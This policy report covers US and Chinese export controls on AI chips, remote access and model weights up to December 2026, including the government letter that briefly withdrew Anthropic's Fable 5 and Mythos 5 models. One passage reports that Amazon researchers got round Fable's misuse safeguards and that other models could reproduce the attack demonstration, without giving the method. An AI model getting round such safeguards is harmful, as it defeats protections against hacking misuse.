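| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | AI chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

### Measuring an AI chip

American officials rate an AI chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip works on. If a chip can handle several lengths, the highest result counts.

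Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 494.5 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives almost the same TPP. This is more than three times the main American limit of 4,800.

### Chips built to fit the rules

Under the first version of the rule, in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if it reached 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data-speed test made some sense, because companies train large models on thousands of connected chips. But it also let Nvidia easily avoid the licence requirement by making two versions for China, the A800 and the H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals but had slower connections.

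| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Listed | Listed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Unlisted | Listed |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Listed | Listed |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Unlisted | Listed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Unlisted | Unlisted |

A year later the Commerce Department closed these loopholes, as IET's *US to enforce new restrictions on China chips* reports. According to Mondaq, it replaced the connection test with performance density, which is the chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is now fully listed if its density is at least 5.92.

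The density test stops a company from replacing one large listed chip with several small unlisted ones. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 250 square millimetres has a density of 8, so it is listed. Spreading the same performance over 800 square millimetres lowers the density to 2.5, which makes the chip unlisted but wastes a lot of expensive silicon.

The 2023 rule also created a middle band, in which exporters could notify BIS before a sale instead of applying for a full licence. Data-centre chips fall into this band if they have a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly missed both sets of thresholds. Its very fast memory, which the rule did not measure, helps a great deal in running a finished model. In April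 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence anyway, and a few months later it agreed to grant licences.

Policy then loosened for much stronger chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) ended its presumption against licences for certain chips going to China, and it now reviews applications case by case when the seller meets set conditions. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The notice lists Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, and AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, as examples. Officials seem to have set these limits to include chips that companies already made, whereas Nvidia had designed new chips to meet the limits in 2022.

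The H200 is still a listed item under the same technical entry, but Washington has become more willing to approve sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Washington reopened H200 sales in the same month that Congress grew more interested in restricting remote access to advanced chips, and calls this a mixed signal. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* contrasts American practice with the older approach, in which governments adjusted controls when threats or technology changed and did not use them as leverage in negotiations.

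### Smuggled chips

The best-known estimate of smuggling, published in 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Court cases involve smaller quantities but provide much firmer evidence. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

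Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official told senators that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

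Huang had resigned in November over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, and Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The suspicion is unproven, and Huang's testimony doesn't show how many chips reached China. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling, so its chief executive's change of mind is fairly good evidence that the smuggling is real.

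A smuggled AI chip is easier to hide than a milling machine because it fits in a suitcase. Its use is harder to conceal, since training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building with a large power supply. Chinese companies could also rent the chips legally in another country, which was simpler than smuggling them.

### Renting a chip abroad

BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent time on one in Malaysia. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes this as a gap in the bureau's powers, which a bill in Congress would close.

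The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before Congress did. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for AI chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and BIS decides applications case by case.

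"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP in total. Each H100 or H200 chip has a TPP of 15,824, so 759 of them exceed the threshold. The rule covers how the owner uses the chips even after the sale. For example, a Norwegian data centre could buy 2,000 H200s and let Chinese customers use 500 of them (7.9 million units) without a licence under this rule. If it later let them use 800 (12.7 million units), it would need a licence, even though no chip had moved.

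The limit is low by the standards of the largest models. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which the American entry for model weights began to apply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as a single whole, so a customer could not avoid it by renting 700 chips in each of several linked centres. Wassenaar's computer formula has no such rule. Renting from unconnected data centres probably remains possible, but would be much less efficient for training one large model.

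The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website offers its users, may be the hardest part to enforce. BIS considers these systems a lesser threat. But the exemption depends on purpose, which is as hard to check here as it is under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on toxic chemicals. The same chips can train a recommender and a language model on the same day, and a cloud provider doesn't always know what its customers are running.

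A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which favours American cloud providers over local ones.

The rule's legal basis is less settled than its thresholds. It requires a licence for a chip's sale or for a later change in the chip's use, but does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Morrison Foerster finds some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements contestable. The bureau states in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Data centres that already serve such customers above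 the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

### A list entry that nobody enforced

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added some weights to the American control list as entry 4E091, part of a larger set of rules on AI chips known as the AI Diffusion Rule.

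The entry used a technical parameter, like the ones for reactors and computers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The entry excluded all published weights, and closed models trained with less computation than the published model trained with the most. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have been controlled.

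*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post, objects that this exclusion left most open-source AI development uncontrolled. But the exclusion was consistent with the public-domain exemptions in other lists, and requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would have achieved very little.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The government formally removed it only in November 2026, through the remote-access rule. For about 22 months, the United States thus had a published entry for AI models that no exporter had to obey. When the government decided to restrict a model in June 2026, it used a letter instead of the entry.

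### Two models withdrawn by letter

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted cyber defence partners. A week earlier the White House had issued an executive order on AI that explicitly barred mandatory government licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

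On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would switch both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to tell users' nationality.

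The Anthropic directive was an "is informed" letter, which BIS had also used for the H20 and other chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that such letters usually concern sales to specific customers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The letter's legal basis did not match its scope very well. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

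It is doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. When a French engineer in Boston asks Fable a question, the "deemed export" rule applies only if the company releases controlled technology to the engineer. The engineer never sees the weights, which stay on the company's servers, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The government could reply that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The Harvard essay finds this reply weak because programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the program as a release of the code.

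Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the order at least legally plausible and distinguishes three things it might control. The model's weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Particular answers might count as controlled know-how if they helped someone build a listed item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The legal basis for controlling access to the whole model is the weakest. He notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January because export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software hosted in the United States.

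The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as making a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic called it a minor finding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including older Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government published no evidence. If Anthropic is right, the order withdrew two models but left the ability that had caused the alarm available in others.

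On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and quicker warnings about misuse.

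Acting without a list took the models offline within hours, while amending a list takes months or years. A letter was also easy to withdraw. Both are advantages in an emergency.

The drawback is that other companies could not learn the rule from the letter, which named two products and set no threshold. A company with a 500-litre reactor can look up whether it needs a licence, but a company with a model as capable as Fable could not. Rozenshtein calls the letter standardless and notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. The order also differed from ordinary catch-all controls, which are vague about the item but specific about the buyer or use, because it named specific items and covered nearly all the world's buyers.

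The government has since moved towards regular review. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the outcome a de facto licensing system and notes that the government has not released its framework, so it is unclear which models it covers. The Center for American Progress also describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

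### China's draft list

China has chosen the more traditional method of writing a list. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Regulators had been consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about such controls since at least July, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

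The draft covers placing a restricted model on servers abroad, but it does not cover giving foreigners access to the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company could let a bank in São Paulo use its model online without a licence, but might need one to install the same model in the bank's own data centre. The American order of June, by contrast, restricted online use by foreigners even though the weights stayed in the United States.

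Technology that is already public through open-source releases or scientific papers is exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. These provisions matter a great deal in China, where leading companies publish the weights of many of their best models. A company could avoid the controls by publishing its technology, unless the government stopped it from doing so. The simplified licences may be meant to give officials a chance to block publication.

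Until the final version of the list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports 40 additions to the registration list, which also cover biotechnology and solar power.

China has restricted some AI exports since August 2020, when it added technology for personalised recommendations to its export control catalogue, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. The United States exempts recommender systems from its remote-access rule because it considers them a lesser threat. The two governments with the most AI expertise disagree about whether a basic commercial use of AI belongs on a control list, which may make a common list harder to agree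 on.

### Why weights fit lists badly

Weights are even easier to copy than encryption software was to share in the 1990s. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released the weights, and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further. Export officials can therefore act only before publication. American courts might limit even that power, since it is unclear whether weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech in case they do.

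A general AI model also uses the same weights to translate a contract, repair a program and look for ways to break into a computer network. A government that lists the weights because of the last ability restricts the other two as well. With chemicals, governments can list nerve agent precursors without restricting paint because these are different substances.

The third difficulty is finding a technical parameter. The 2025 entry, 4E091, used the amount of computation in training, which developers can calculate. This used to be a reasonable guide to what a model could do, but it is becoming a poor one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that better methods account for most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state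 of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The 2025 entry would not have covered those models even if the government had enforced it.

Officials could lower the limit, but they would have to keep lowering it. Wassenaar's members had the opposite problem with computers and kept raising their limit. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to catch the same ability, and to 1.2 × 10^24 after four. A falling limit would cover more and more developers, including universities and small companies. Toner describes this problem with her analogy of a shrinking uranium bomb.

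A list could instead define a model by what it can do, such as breaking into a test network without help, which would be closer to the actual danger. But the result depends on the test, the tools the model has and how hard the testers try. Unlike a reactor's volume, which stays the same after export, the result can also change after release when somebody finds a better way to use the model.

### What governments can still control

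The usual reply is that governments don't need to list weights, because a powerful model also depends on things that are harder to copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Chips are the best candidate for control because they are physical objects, very few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a buyer needs large numbers of them. Kaplan's evidence weakens the case for controlling chips less than the case for controlling weights. He also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments to find better methods. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival's progress even when no single training run crosses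 a threshold. They are much less useful for keeping an existing ability out of reach, because reproducing that ability takes fewer chips each year.

Large data centres are hard to hide and need staff, electricity and replacement parts. The remote-access rule takes advantage of this by making data-centre owners check who their customers are. The rule depends on suppliers that need American technology, so it will weaken if Chinese companies learn to make enough good chips of their own.

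Hosted access, in which customers use a model on its developer's servers, gives officials the most precise control. The developer can refuse requests for hacking help while still answering requests for translation, which no control on the weights can do. Fable's filters already work this way, although they block many harmless requests and determined users sometimes get past them. A developer can also close an account or correct a filter the same day it finds a problem.

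These measures work only on companies a government can order to comply, and only while the model stays on their servers. The Chinese model that reproduced the Fable demonstration comes from a developer that publishes its models' weights. The US government cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded, and no provider can refuse requests from a user who runs the model at home.
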